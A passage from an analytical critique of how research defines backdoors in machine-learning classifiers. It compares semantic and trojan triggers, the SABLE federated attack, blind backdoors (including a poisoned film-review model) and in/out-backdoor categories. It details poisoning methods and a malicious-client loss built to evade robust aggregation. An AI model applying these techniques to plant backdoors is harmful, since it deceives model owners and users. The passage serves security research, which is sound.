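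Comparing backdoor accuracy with a clean model's does not fully solve this. Suppose two honest training runs each produce a model with 92% accuracy that labels five cars as birds, and the models share only two of these errors. If $X^*$ contains the second model's five errors, backdoor accuracy is 100% for the second model and 40% for the first. The difference of 60 percentage points looks like the effect of an attack, even though both runs were honest.

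The smallest change that repairs the definition is to choose $X^*$ before looking at the model's answers. Gu and colleagues' function $\mathcal{P}$ can express this. The attacker first chooses a rule, such as $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ for green cars, and $X^*$ then contains only inputs that satisfy it. These inputs may still share no feature, because a rule can also be a list of unrelated pictures. To find out whether the model responds to a feature, researchers have to test it on inputs that satisfy the rule but were not in the attacker's training data. If the model has learned the feature rather than memorised a list, it should mislabel new green cars too.

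A definition that required backdoor inputs to share a feature would exclude real attacks. The attacker in Bhagoji et al. wanted the wrong label for a single image of a sandal, and a watermark needs only a secret list of inputs. Both can satisfy Definition 2 with a set of inputs fixed in advance, but a result on such a set is not evidence that the model will mislabel any other input.

### Later use of the definitions

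Möllering and both industrial supervisors of the thesis co-wrote *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), which develops the thesis's idea of asking clients to check each new global model. *BaFFLe* keeps the formula for backdoor accuracy but allows $X^*$ to contain inputs from several classes, and it omits the separate definitions of backdoor types. It credits Chen and colleagues for its naming conventions and does not cite the thesis. One of its two experiments flips the label of a whole class of handwritten characters. The paper calls the result a backdoored model and does not formally distinguish it from the semantic backdoor in the other experiment.

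Andreina and colleagues also note that defenders cannot use backdoor accuracy to detect an attack, because only the attacker knows the backdoor inputs. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves can measure it.

There is little sign that others adopted the thesis's definitions. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives its own formal description. *Hammer and Anvil*, a recent theory of federated backdoors, describes the distinction between artificial and semantic triggers in words and takes it from a survey. Backdoor accuracy is widely used, but Chen and colleagues defined the same measure two years before the thesis.

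## Semantic and trojan backdoors

Definition 2 covers both a model that mislabels photographs of green cars and one that mislabels digits that have a bright dot in the corner. Möllering separates these two cases with Definitions 4 and 5. Each repeats the requirements of Definition 2 and adds a condition on whether the attacker's inputs occur in the ordinary data.

### Definitions 4 and 5

A classifier $f^*$ has a semantic backdoor functionality (Definition 4) if it meets three conditions:

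1. It performs like the clean model on ordinary inputs: $\mathrm{acc}_{D_{test}}(f^*) \approx \mathrm{acc}_{D_{test}}(f_\theta)$.
2. It gives the attacker's inputs the target label, which is not their true label: $B_{D_{adv},y_t}(f^*) \approx 1$, and $f^*(x) = y_t \ne f(x)$ for every $(x,y) \in D_{adv}$.
3. The attacker's inputs appear in the natural data: $D_{adv} \subseteq (D_{train} \cup D_{test})$.

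A trojaned backdoor functionality (Definition 5) has the same first two conditions, but the third becomes

$$D_{adv} \cap (D_{train} \cup D_{test}) = \emptyset.$$

All of the attacker's inputs come from the training or test data in a semantic backdoor, while none of them do in a trojan backdoor. The pictures of green cars come from CIFAR-10, so any selection of them meets the third condition of Definition 4.

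The digit recogniser in *BadNets* is an example of a trojan backdoor. Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in all the original pictures, so neither trigger occurs in the ordinary data. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the model gave the target label to at least 99.91% of the test pictures with the trigger, and its error rate on ordinary pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

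The second condition is slightly inconsistent because it requires a backdoor accuracy close to 1 but also requires the target label for every input, which would make the accuracy exactly 1. A success rate of 99.91% meets the first requirement but not the second. The smallest fix is to require $y_t \ne f(x)$ for every input but drop the requirement that $f^*(x) = y_t$ for every input.

Neither definition covers an attack without a fixed target label. In another *BadNets* experiment, a yellow square on a traffic sign made the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer, and the network classified only 1.3% of the stamped signs correctly. With three classes, each sign had two wrong labels, so backdoor accuracy for either one would be about 50% if both were equally frequent. Gu and colleagues' own definition does cover this attack, because it only requires the answer to differ from that of an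 honestly trained network. Some of the errors would have happened without the backdoor, because the yellow square lowered even an honest network's accuracy from 90% to 82%.

### Who has to alter the input

A trojan backdoor does nothing until someone adds the trigger. Möllering notes that the attacker therefore has to act both during training and when the model is in use. With a semantic backdoor that targets green cars, for example, anyone who photographs a green car triggers the wrong answer, without knowing that the backdoor exists.

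Möllering considers semantic backdoors the most advanced of the three types, for two reasons. They are harder to detect than label flipping, because the model mislabels only a very specific subset of the data. They also take less effort than trojan backdoors, because the attacker can use unmodified natural data.

The first reason applies even more strongly to trojan backdoors than to semantic ones. An accuracy check on ordinary pictures is less likely to reveal a pixel trigger, because none of those pictures contains it.

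The second reason depends on how easily the attacker can find suitable pictures. An attacker can stamp a pattern onto any number of pictures, but CIFAR-10 has only 30 green cars. Taking new photographs can be slow. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) mentions a face recognition training set that apparently required more than 3,000 photographs of people with the trigger objects. The paper's easier method is to search public image collections for pictures that happen to contain a suitable second object and relabel them. The object then acted as a trigger in models trained on those pictures. These backdoors meet the third condition of Definition 4 because the pictures were in the collection from the start.

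Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because an attacker who can alter the input could fool the model without poisoning it first. Gu and colleagues nevertheless expect backdoors to remain a threat even if defenders learn to stop adversarial examples. Neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat that input differently, so a defence cannot simply prevent this behaviour.

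A trigger that occurs naturally can activate the backdoor when the attacker does not want it to. If the trigger is a green car, for example, owners of green cars might notice the errors and report them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can avoid this by choosing a feature that nobody else will supply, such as a special hat or pair of glasses. They still call this a semantic backdoor, because the camera photographs the actual hat and nobody modifies the digital image.

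By that criterion, a single model can have both types of backdoor with the same trigger. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs and trained a network to read them as speed-limit signs, which it did for 90.3% of the test pictures with the square. They then photographed a stop sign with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues would class the pasted square as a pixel pattern and the real note as a semantic trigger. Under Definition 5, both are trojan triggers because neither kind of picture was in the original dataset.

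Other researchers use "semantic" only for meaningful features that occur naturally. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) gives clothing colour, accessories and background objects as examples, and contrasts them with artificial stickers. A Post-it note would not be a semantic trigger by this definition, even in an unedited photograph.

### Rare and common features

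The first condition, that the backdoored model be about as accurate as the clean one, limits how common a semantic trigger can be. Green cars are too rare to lower main-task accuracy noticeably. But if the trigger were a car on a road, and 600 of 10,000 test pictures showed one, accuracy could fall by 6 percentage points, too much to meet the condition. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that the main task and the backdoor require different answers to the same inputs, so a model can do well at both only if those inputs are a small share of the total.

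The limit does not apply to trojan backdoors, because the ordinary test set contains no triggered inputs. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify every digit stamped with a trigger as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of stamped images. Its error rate on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. A trojan trigger can thus affect every class with little or no loss of main-task accuracy.

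Training a network to recognise a trigger can still damage the main task. The traffic-sign experiments used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. With the bomb, average accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The first condition compares only the averages, so this model would meet it with a tolerance of three percentage points.

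The same condition also fails to distinguish semantic backdoors from label flipping when a task has many classes, because flipping one class barely lowers accuracy. If $D_{adv}$ contains every picture of the flipped class in the dataset, the model meets both Definition 3 and Definition 4.

### Where the dividing line fails

Suppose a model labels every green car as a bird, including one in a new photograph that is in neither the training nor the test data. If $D_{adv}$ contains only this photograph, the backdoor is a trojan by Definition 5, even though nobody added anything to the photograph.

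Möllering describes the inputs that a trained model receives in use as new data that does not overlap with its training data. Unless someone happens to submit a picture from the test set, every input that triggers the backdoor in practice lies outside both the training and test sets. An attack could therefore count as semantic when researchers test it but as a trojan once the public uses the model.

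Even the thesis's own experiments do not fit a literal reading of Definition 4. Möllering measured backdoor accuracy on noisy copies that are not identical to any picture in CIFAR-10, so they meet the third condition of Definition 5. So do the rotated and cropped copies that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used. In both cases the alteration has nothing to do with the trigger, since the cars were green in the original pictures.

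Other sets fit neither definition. Suppose $D_{adv}$ consists of 100 pictures of green cars, 60 from CIFAR-10 and 40 new ones, and the model labels them all as birds. Because only 60 of the pictures are in the data, the set is neither contained in the data nor disjoint from it. One could split it into a semantic backdoor and a trojan backdoor, but the model responds to the same colour in both. A single new picture among the 100 would be enough to cause this problem.

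An attack on a single image can meet Definition 4 without relying on any feature that could properly be called semantic. Bhagoji and colleagues made a model classify one Fashion-MNIST sandal as a sneaker. Möllering's overview of earlier work classifies this attack as semantic, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues group it with pixel-pattern backdoors, even though they describe it elsewhere as changing the model's output for one randomly picked image. Neither category fits well, because the attacker adds no pattern to the sandal and the misclassification need not depend on anything the sandal shares with other images.

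The type of a backdoor can also depend on whether $D_{train}$ includes the attacker's own data. Gu and colleagues implanted their backdoors by adding stamped pictures to the training set. If $D_{train}$ includes those pictures, an attacker's set that contains them no longer meets Definition 5. In federated learning, the malicious client's data are also part of the training data, so poisoning could change the backdoor's type.

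Labels cause a similar difficulty because the elements of these sets are pairs of an input and a label. $D_{adv}$ contains green cars with the true label "car", but a malicious client trains on them with the label "bird". In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker held all the training pictures of green cars. If we compare the pairs literally, relabelling these pictures removes them from $D_{train}$, and the backdoor is no longer semantic. Both difficulties disappear if $D_{train}$ means the clean, correctly labelled data from before the attack. Möllering probably intended this, since the third condition refers to "the natural data".

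Under that reading, the type of a backdoor still depends on which pictures someone happened to collect. If the server adds the new photograph of the green car to its test set, a trojan backdoor becomes a semantic one, although the model, the trigger and the photograph have not changed. The server in federated learning cannot check the condition, because it has no access to the clients' training data.

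### Using a distribution instead of datasets

Most of these difficulties arise because Möllering defines "natural" by two finite datasets, which are only samples of the inputs that a model may receive. The thesis distinguishes true accuracy, the probability that the model correctly labels an input drawn from the real distribution, from accuracy measured on a finite dataset, which researchers use because they do not know that distribution. Definitions 4 and 5 do not distinguish between the sample and the distribution for the attacker's inputs.

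*BaFFLe*, by Andreina and colleagues, including Möllering, distinguishes the set of all backdoor inputs, $\mathcal{X}^*$, from the finite sample used to measure backdoor accuracy, $X^*$. If the backdoor inputs are pictures of green cars, a new picture of a green car belongs to $\mathcal{X}^*$ even if it is not in $X^*$. The paper does not divide backdoors into types, so it does not need to specify which members of $\mathcal{X}^*$ are natural.

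One can repair the dividing line by combining this idea with Gu and colleagues' function $\mathcal{P}$, which equals 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of inputs that the model would receive if there were no attacker. A backdoor is then semantic if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{P}(x) = 1] > 0$$

and a trojan if this probability is zero. The third condition now concerns the trigger and no longer a list of pictures. Green cars occur without an attacker, so the new photograph, the noisy copies and the mixed set of 100 pictures all belong to a semantic backdoor. The bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark remains a trojan trigger.

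This version does not solve the single-sandal problem. If $\mathcal{P}$ equals 1 only for that exact picture, the chance of receiving it again is practically zero, so the attack counts as a trojan even though nobody adds anything to the input. To exclude such cases, the definition would also have to require a feature that several inputs can share.

A yes-or-no condition also doesn't capture how rare a natural trigger is. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall worked better than the one for green cars. They suspect that green cars are more like the honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor.

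In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. The trigger is a natural feature, since hats already occur in ImageNet, but the attacker altered the pictures both in training and when the model was used.

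They also describe triggers that need no poisoning. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes the label "deer" more likely. If the tennis ball caused this error on nearly every picture in some class, the unpoisoned model would meet Definition 5, because it has the same accuracy as the clean model (it is the clean model) and the altered pictures are not in the data. Requiring a minimum gain in backdoor accuracy over the clean model, the fix that helped with Definition 2, would exclude this case.

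Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions about the data, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial". Their argument concerns a defender who has only a dataset and must work out which features an attacker added. Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger and can usually say whether it also occurs naturally in the data. They can therefore use the data distribution to define the type of backdoor, but the server cannot use it as a test because it does not know the trigger.

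### Sunglasses edited into photographs

For the hats, whether the feature occurs naturally is a separate question from whether someone altered the particular input. Classifying by either question gives the same result for a green car or a pixel pattern, but not for other triggers.

| Input | Does the feature occur without an attacker? | Does someone edit the digital picture? | Type by Definitions 4 and 5 |
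|---|---|---|---|
| Green car from CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | Semantic |
| New photograph of a green car | Yes | No | Trojan |
| Photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note | Hardly ever | No | Trojan |
| Portrait with sunglasses edited in | Yes | Yes | Trojan |
| Digit with a bright pixel in the corner | No | Yes | Trojan |

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) presents SABLE, a federated attack built around the fourth case. Its triggers look like a natural part of the scene. To make them, the attacker gives the image-editing model MGIE a photograph and a short instruction, such as to add black sunglasses to the person. MGIE changes only the area around the eyes. The researchers discarded edited images with visible faults, such as distorted faces.

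A malicious client trains on three kinds of data: clean pictures with their true labels, edited pictures with the target label, and pairs that contain the same picture before and after editing. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{mal} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_{sep}\,\mathcal{L}_{sep} + \lambda_{reg}\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, penalises wrong answers, where the right answer for an edited picture is the target label. The second term uses the pairs. If $x^c$ is the clean picture, $x^t$ the edited one and $\phi$ the network's internal representation just before its last layer, then

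$$\mathcal{L}_{sep} = \max\!\big(0,\ \delta - \lVert \phi(x^c) - \phi(x^t) \rVert_2^2\big).$$

This term pushes the two representations apart until their squared distance reaches $\delta$. With $\delta = 4$, a pair at a squared distance of 1 adds a penalty of 3, and a pair at 4 or more adds none. The two pictures differ only in the sunglasses, so the network learns to react to the sunglasses rather than the face or background. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$, is the average squared difference between the client's parameters and those of the global model. It keeps the update close to what an honest client might send. The factors $\lambda_{sep}$ and $\lambda_{reg}$ weight the last two terms.

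SABLE is model poisoning because the client changes its training objective, even though it does not scale up the update. Herath and colleagues also mention a step, modelled on Neurotoxin, that weakens changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data, but they do not include it in their step-by-step algorithm.

The attack was tested on two tasks, each with eight clients, two of them malicious. All eight took part in every round, and each held a biased selection of classes. The first task was to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey in 8,000 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each malicious client had 300 portraits with added sunglasses, all labelled "black hair". The second task used 4,000 pictures from a German traffic-sign dataset. Each malicious client had 100 pictures of stop signs with a small blue hat just above the sign, all labelled as a different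 sign that regulates priority.

The server combined the updates in five ways. Besides federated averaging, it used:

- trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging;
- MultiKrum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates close to the others;
- FLAME, which filters and clips updates and adds noise;
- FilterFL, which tries to identify and remove the backdoor part of an update.

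For comparison, the researchers ran a simpler attack in the style of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. It mixed clean and triggered images but omitted the two extra loss terms. They set its scaling factor to 1, which removes the main advantage of model replacement. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent, with the simpler attack first and SABLE second.

| Aggregation | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
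|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.2 / 81.3 | 91.6 / 91.7 | 96.6 / 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 / 86.5 | 84.7 / 83.6 | 97.8 / 99.4 |
| MultiKrum | 52.1 / 84.5 | 79.1 / 94.5 | 63.4 / 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 / 59.8 | 70.3 / 80.2 | 98.8 / 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 / 87.8 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 89.8 / 90.0 |

SABLE's advantage was largest under MultiKrum, which rejects updates that are far from the others, but the attack sometimes lowered main-task accuracy. On hair colour with ResNet-18 under MultiKrum, this accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. Under federated averaging, the gap between the two attacks was much smaller. In some settings, main-task accuracy was higher with the malicious clients than without them, probably because those clients also contributed clean pictures.

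A separate test varied how many of ten clients were malicious. With four malicious clients, backdoor accuracy reached 100% under federated averaging, trimmed mean and MultiKrum.

Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial corner patches substantially underestimate the threat from attackers who use natural triggers and adapt to the server's defences. Their tables support only part of this conclusion. Both attacks in the comparison used natural-looking triggers, so the difference between them comes from the training objective, not the type of trigger. Testing whether sunglasses are harder to defend against than a corner patch would require running SABLE with each trigger. The researchers themselves note that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past the defences.

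The results also depend on frequent participation by malicious clients, which made up a quarter of the participants in every round. The figures are averages over the last ten rounds, while the attack was still going on, so they measure what Lian and colleagues call exposure rather than persistence.

The number of these models that have a backdoor by Möllering's definitions depends on the tolerances. Suppose backdoor accuracy must be at least 90%, and main-task accuracy may be at most five percentage points below that of the model trained by the six honest clients. SABLE then meets the first two conditions in six of the 15 settings, four of them with traffic signs. None of the ResNet-18 models for hair colour qualifies. The tables also omit the clean model's backdoor accuracy on the edited portraits, so they don't show how often dark sunglasses lead even a clean model to answer "black hair".

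Where SABLE meets the first two conditions, it is a trojan backdoor. The edited pictures are in neither of the original datasets, so they satisfy Definition 5 just as a digit with a bright pixel does. Herath and colleagues nevertheless call their triggers semantic and "in-distribution", meaning that such pictures could plausibly occur in the ordinary data. If the attacker had relabelled CelebA portraits of people who really wore sunglasses, the backdoor would have been semantic by Definition 4, even if the model had learned the same response.

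If the definitions refer to the distribution instead of the datasets, SABLE's two triggers belong to different types, although the attacker made both with the same editing tool. The sunglasses backdoor is semantic because people wear sunglasses without an attacker's help. Stop signs rarely have blue hats above them, and someone would normally have to put one there, so the hat is closer to Gu and colleagues' Post-it note than to a green car.

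Treating sunglasses as a natural trigger also makes the first condition harder to meet. Suppose 4% of the people in the test set wear sunglasses, and a quarter of those have black hair. A backdoor that responded to real sunglasses as well as edited ones would misclassify the other three quarters, which could lower main-task accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. Honest clients' data would probably also include correctly labelled portraits of people in sunglasses, and training on these would weaken the backdoor.

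It is not yet known whether real sunglasses trigger SABLE's backdoor. The threat model describes a grey-haired person who puts on sunglasses and stands in front of a camera, but the experiments used edited pictures for both training and testing. Herath and colleagues leave tests with real accessories and printed signs to future work. Some evidence comes from centrally trained models. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used seven everyday objects as triggers, after an earlier study with real eyeglasses and sunglasses had produced mixed results on a small set of images. Herath and colleagues cite this work as evidence that backdoors with worn objects can survive changes in viewpoint and image noise.

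## A backdoor as a second task, and other later definitions

Möllering's definitions describe a backdoor by a set of chosen inputs and the one wrong label they receive. A year later, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who had both worked on the green-car attack, gave a broader definition in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They define a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks and switches to the second when an input contains the trigger.

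### The definition

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the domain of ordinary inputs and $\mathcal{X}^*$ the set of all inputs that activate the backdoor. The main task is the correct labelling $f$. The second task, $m^*$, consists of the answers the attacker wants. A model $f^*$ is backdoored if

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}^* \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x) = m^*(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}^*.$$

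Three functions describe the attack. The predicate $Bd(x)$ equals 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so it determines which inputs belong to $\mathcal{X}^*$. The function $\mu$ turns an ordinary input into one with the trigger. The function $\nu(x, y)$ takes an input and its correct label and returns the label the attacker wants when the trigger is present. This label must be one the model already uses, because both tasks share the same set of outputs.

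Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov specify that $\mathcal{X}^*$ and $\mathcal{X}$ share no inputs when the backdoor is a pixel pattern or physical object. For semantic backdoors, $\mathcal{X}^*$ is a subset of $\mathcal{X}$. The table gives the notation for green cars and for the *BadNets* digits with a bright pixel in the corner.

| | Green cars | Digits with a bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{X}$ | pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes | handwritten digits with a dark corner |
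| $Bd(x) = 1$ if | $x$ shows a green car | the corner pixel is bright |
| $\mu(x)$ | not needed, but could repaint a red car for training | brightens the corner pixel |
| $\nu(x, y)$ | "bird" | a fixed digit, or the next digit up |
| $\mathcal{X}^*$ | part of $\mathcal{X}$ | outside $\mathcal{X}$ |
| The main task covers | everything except green cars | every ordinary digit |

For an image of a red car, $Bd(x) = 0$ and the model must answer "car", while for a green car, $Bd(x) = 1$ and the model must answer $\nu(x, \text{car})$, which is "bird". In a digit recognition example with $\nu(x, y) = y + 1$, the model must label an ordinary 7 as 7, but it must answer 8 if the attacker brightens the image's corner pixel.

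With a semantic backdoor, the attacker may use $\mu$ to create extra training examples but cannot apply it once the model is in use, because other people supply the inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a model classify every film review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. Few reviews mention him, so they created training examples by replacing a random part of other reviews with his name. The backdoor also worked on unedited reviews that mention him. The type of a backdoor therefore depends on how the trigger gets into the input when the model is in use, not on how the attacker made the training data.

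As written, the predicate $Bd$ is defined only on $\mathcal{X}$, but a digit with a bright corner pixel lies outside $\mathcal{X}$, so the domain of $Bd$ has to include $\mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{X}^*$.

### Main-task accuracy without the triggered inputs

Möllering's Definitions 2 and 4 measure main-task accuracy on the whole test set, including the inputs the backdoored model is meant to get wrong. The two-task definition leaves those inputs out. In the earlier example, the trigger is a car on a road, which appears in 600 of 10,000 test pictures. If the clean model labels 92% of every kind of picture correctly, and the backdoored model calls all 600 cars birds but is otherwise unchanged, accuracy on the whole test set falls from 92% to 86.5%. Accuracy on the other 9,400 pictures stays at 92%, so the two conditions no longer conflict when the trigger is common.

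But this also lets in attacks that few people would call hidden. If $\mathcal{X}^*$ contains every car, a model that labels all cars as birds can meet both conditions, so label flipping counts as a backdoor. If $\mathcal{X}^*$ contains all of $\mathcal{X}$, the main task covers no inputs, and a model retrained for another purpose also counts.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude such cases in the accompanying text, where they write that the model's accuracy on the main task should be similar to a normal model's, and that inputs with a semantic trigger should be a small subset of $\mathcal{X}$ because the two tasks conflict there. Under their formal conditions, however, the tasks cannot conflict, since the main task does not apply to $\mathcal{X}^*$. If "accuracy on the main task" means accuracy on all of $\mathcal{X}$, the clash in the older definitions returns. A cleaner solution is to measure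 accuracy outside $\mathcal{X}^*$ and separately limit the share of ordinary inputs that $\mathcal{X}^*$ may contain.

### More than one target label

Under Definition 1, all of the attacker's inputs come from one class and receive one target label. The function $\nu$ allows a different answer for every input, and the second task may be unrelated to the first. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. One pixel pattern made the model add the digits, so it output 10 for 73, and another made it multiply them, so it output 21. Under Definition 1, the adding backdoor would count as 90 separate backdoors, one for each number from 10 to 99.

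Another model counted the faces in a photograph, with the possible answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more". When one particular pixel was switched off, the same five outputs instead indicated which of four people was in the picture, or that none of them was. Someone who could see only the published counts could use this backdoor to track a person.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the clean model first and the backdoored model second. The first three rows use ImageNet, where the attacker wanted the model to label every picture with the trigger as "hen".

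| Main task | Trigger | Second task | Main-task accuracy | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 69.1 | 0 / 99 |
| Recognise objects | Single pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 68.9 | 0 / 99 |
| Recognise objects | Toy figure in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 68.7 | 0 / 99 |
| Read numbers | Pixel pattern | Add the digits | 95.8 / 96.0 | 10 / 95 |
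| Read numbers | Another pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8 / 96.0 | 1 / 95 |
| Count faces | Single pixel | Identify four people | 87.3 / 86.9 | 4 / 62 |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4 / 91.3 | 53 / 98 |

The clean model's 10% score on addition comes from correct readings rather than mistakes, because the numbers 00 to 09 equal the sum of their digits. Similarly, about half the film reviews were probably positive already, which would explain the 53%.

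These overlaps show that the definition lacks a requirement that the second task differ from the first. If $\nu(x, y) = y$, a perfectly accurate clean model counts as backdoored. Definitions 4 and 5 avoid this by requiring the target label to be wrong. Requiring every answer to be wrong would be too strict for addition, but researchers can exclude inputs on which the two tasks agree from the measurement.

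### Exact answers on every input

Both conditions, taken literally, require a perfect model. None of the models in the table meets them, since each makes mistakes on its main task. The face counter's backdoor also succeeds only 62% of the time, well below the "close to 1" in Möllering's definitions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% high for such a hard task, and the clean model scored only 4%.

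The literal conditions are also too easy to meet if the second task can be chosen after training. For any clean model with 92% accuracy, let $\mathcal{X}^*$ be the inputs it gets wrong and $m^*$ the wrong answers it gives. The model is then right everywhere outside $\mathcal{X}^*$ and performs $m^*$ perfectly inside it, so every imperfect model would have a backdoor. Definition 2 had a similar problem with sets of errors picked after training, but it at least required the errors to share one source class and one target label.

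The repairs to Definition 2 also work here. The attacker has to choose $Bd$ and $\nu$ before training, and the conditions allow a loss of at most $\epsilon$ on the main task and require a gain of at least $\gamma$ on the second:

$$\Pr_{x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}^*}[f_\theta(x) = f(x)] - \Pr_{x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}^*}[f^*(x) = f(x)] \le \epsilon,$$

$$\Pr_{x \in \mathcal{X}^*}[f^*(x) = m^*(x)] - \Pr_{x \in \mathcal{X}^*}[f_\theta(x) = m^*(x)] \ge \gamma.$$

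With $\gamma$ at 50 percentage points, the face counter qualifies with a gain of 58 points, but the review classifier, which gains only 45, does not. It should qualify, since its backdoor works 98% of the time. If the second condition is measured only on negative reviews, where the two tasks require different labels, the clean model should start near 9%, its ordinary error rate, and the review classifier would qualify easily.

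### Where the ordinary inputs end

Because $\mathcal{X}$ is a domain and not a dataset, it includes new photographs of green cars as well as those in CIFAR-10. This removes the main fault of Definitions 4 and 5, under which the same backdoor could be semantic on old pictures and a trojan on new ones.

It is difficult to specify what $\mathcal{X}$ contains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call it the domain of "actual images", in contrast to modified ones. It cannot contain every grid of pixels that the network accepts, because it would then include a digit with a bright corner, and pixel-pattern backdoors would be impossible.

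Their toy figure does not fit this contrast. During training they represented it with green and yellow rectangles drawn onto the pictures, but they tested it with unedited photographs taken in a zoo with the real toy in view. They still classify physical triggers, like pixel patterns, as outside $\mathcal{X}$, because the attacker has to put the object into the scene. Two years earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had called a special hat or pair of glasses a semantic trigger because nobody edits the digital image.

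If a visitor who owns the same toy photographs it in front of the same animal, the picture may be indistinguishable from the attacker's. Only one of them would belong to $\mathcal{X}$, so membership depends on who placed the toy there and why, not just on the image. The definition can depend on images alone again if $\mathcal{X}$ contains whatever could occur without an attacker, as in the distribution-based version of Möllering's definitions, but the toy is then a rare semantic trigger.

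### In-backdoors and out-backdoors

In federated learning, the ordinary data are also divided among clients, and some researchers classify backdoors by what those clients hold. Abad and colleagues look at the target label. If $a$ is the label the attacker wants and $S$ the collection of all clients' datasets, they distinguish

- an in-backdoor, where at least one client has an example with the label $a$;
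- an out-backdoor, where no client does.

They also classify backdoors by trigger, listing edge backdoors, which use rare inputs; semantic backdoors, where the attacker changes only the labels; and pixel-pattern backdoors, with single-pixel triggers as a special case. These categories can overlap because the first is based on how rare the input is, and the other two on whether and how the attacker alters it. An unusual enough green car could be both an edge trigger and a semantic one.

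Abad and colleagues also write that a semantic backdoor needs boosting to survive the averaging. This claim concerns the attack's strength, not the definition of a semantic trigger. It is also too general, because Dao and colleagues' repeated attacks with rare natural inputs succeeded on handwriting without scaling any update.

The target label and the trigger vary independently. An attacker can make a model classify green cars or stamped cars as "bird". With either trigger, this is an in-backdoor if some client has pictures of birds and an out-backdoor if no client does.

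Suppose a ten-class model has an output for "bird", but the clients' pictures cover only the other nine classes. If a malicious client labels its green cars "bird" and trains on them, a client now has examples of that label, so the attack counts as an in-backdoor under the formula. The same would be true of every attack that relabels training data, which would leave the out-backdoor category almost empty. $S$ therefore has to exclude the attacker's poisoned examples.

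With that correction, out-backdoors are possible but unusual. The network must have an output that nobody's data uses, such as one reserved in a face-recognition system for an employee who has not yet joined. The backdoor may also be hard to maintain. In ordinary classifier training, every honest example has some other label and so pushes the unused label's score down. *Chameleon* found that honest examples with the target label can slow forgetting, but an out-backdoor has no such examples. Abad and colleagues do not test whether out-backdoors fade faster.

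They credit the idea of an out-backdoor to Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020), but *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* defines it differently. It requires the inputs to be missing from the honest clients' data and the target label to be present. Its example is a model that distinguishes dogs from rabbits. An attacker who relabels dogs as rabbits creates an in-backdoor, while one who adds photographs of frogs labeled "dog" creates an out-backdoor.

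The frogs are an in-backdoor under Abad and colleagues' rule, because clients have examples labelled "dog". No attack can be an out-backdoor under both definitions, since one requires the target label to be present and the other requires it to be absent. The table applies both rules to the honest clients' data.

| Attack | Do honest clients have such inputs? | Do they have the target label? | Abad and colleagues | Kerkouche and colleagues |
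|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cars as "bird", green cars widely held | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Green cars as "bird", only the attacker has green cars | No | Yes | In | Out |
| Stamped cars as "bird" | No | Yes | In | Out |
| Green cars as an unused label, green cars widely held | Yes | No | Out | In |
| Stamped cars as an unused label | No | No | Out | Neither |

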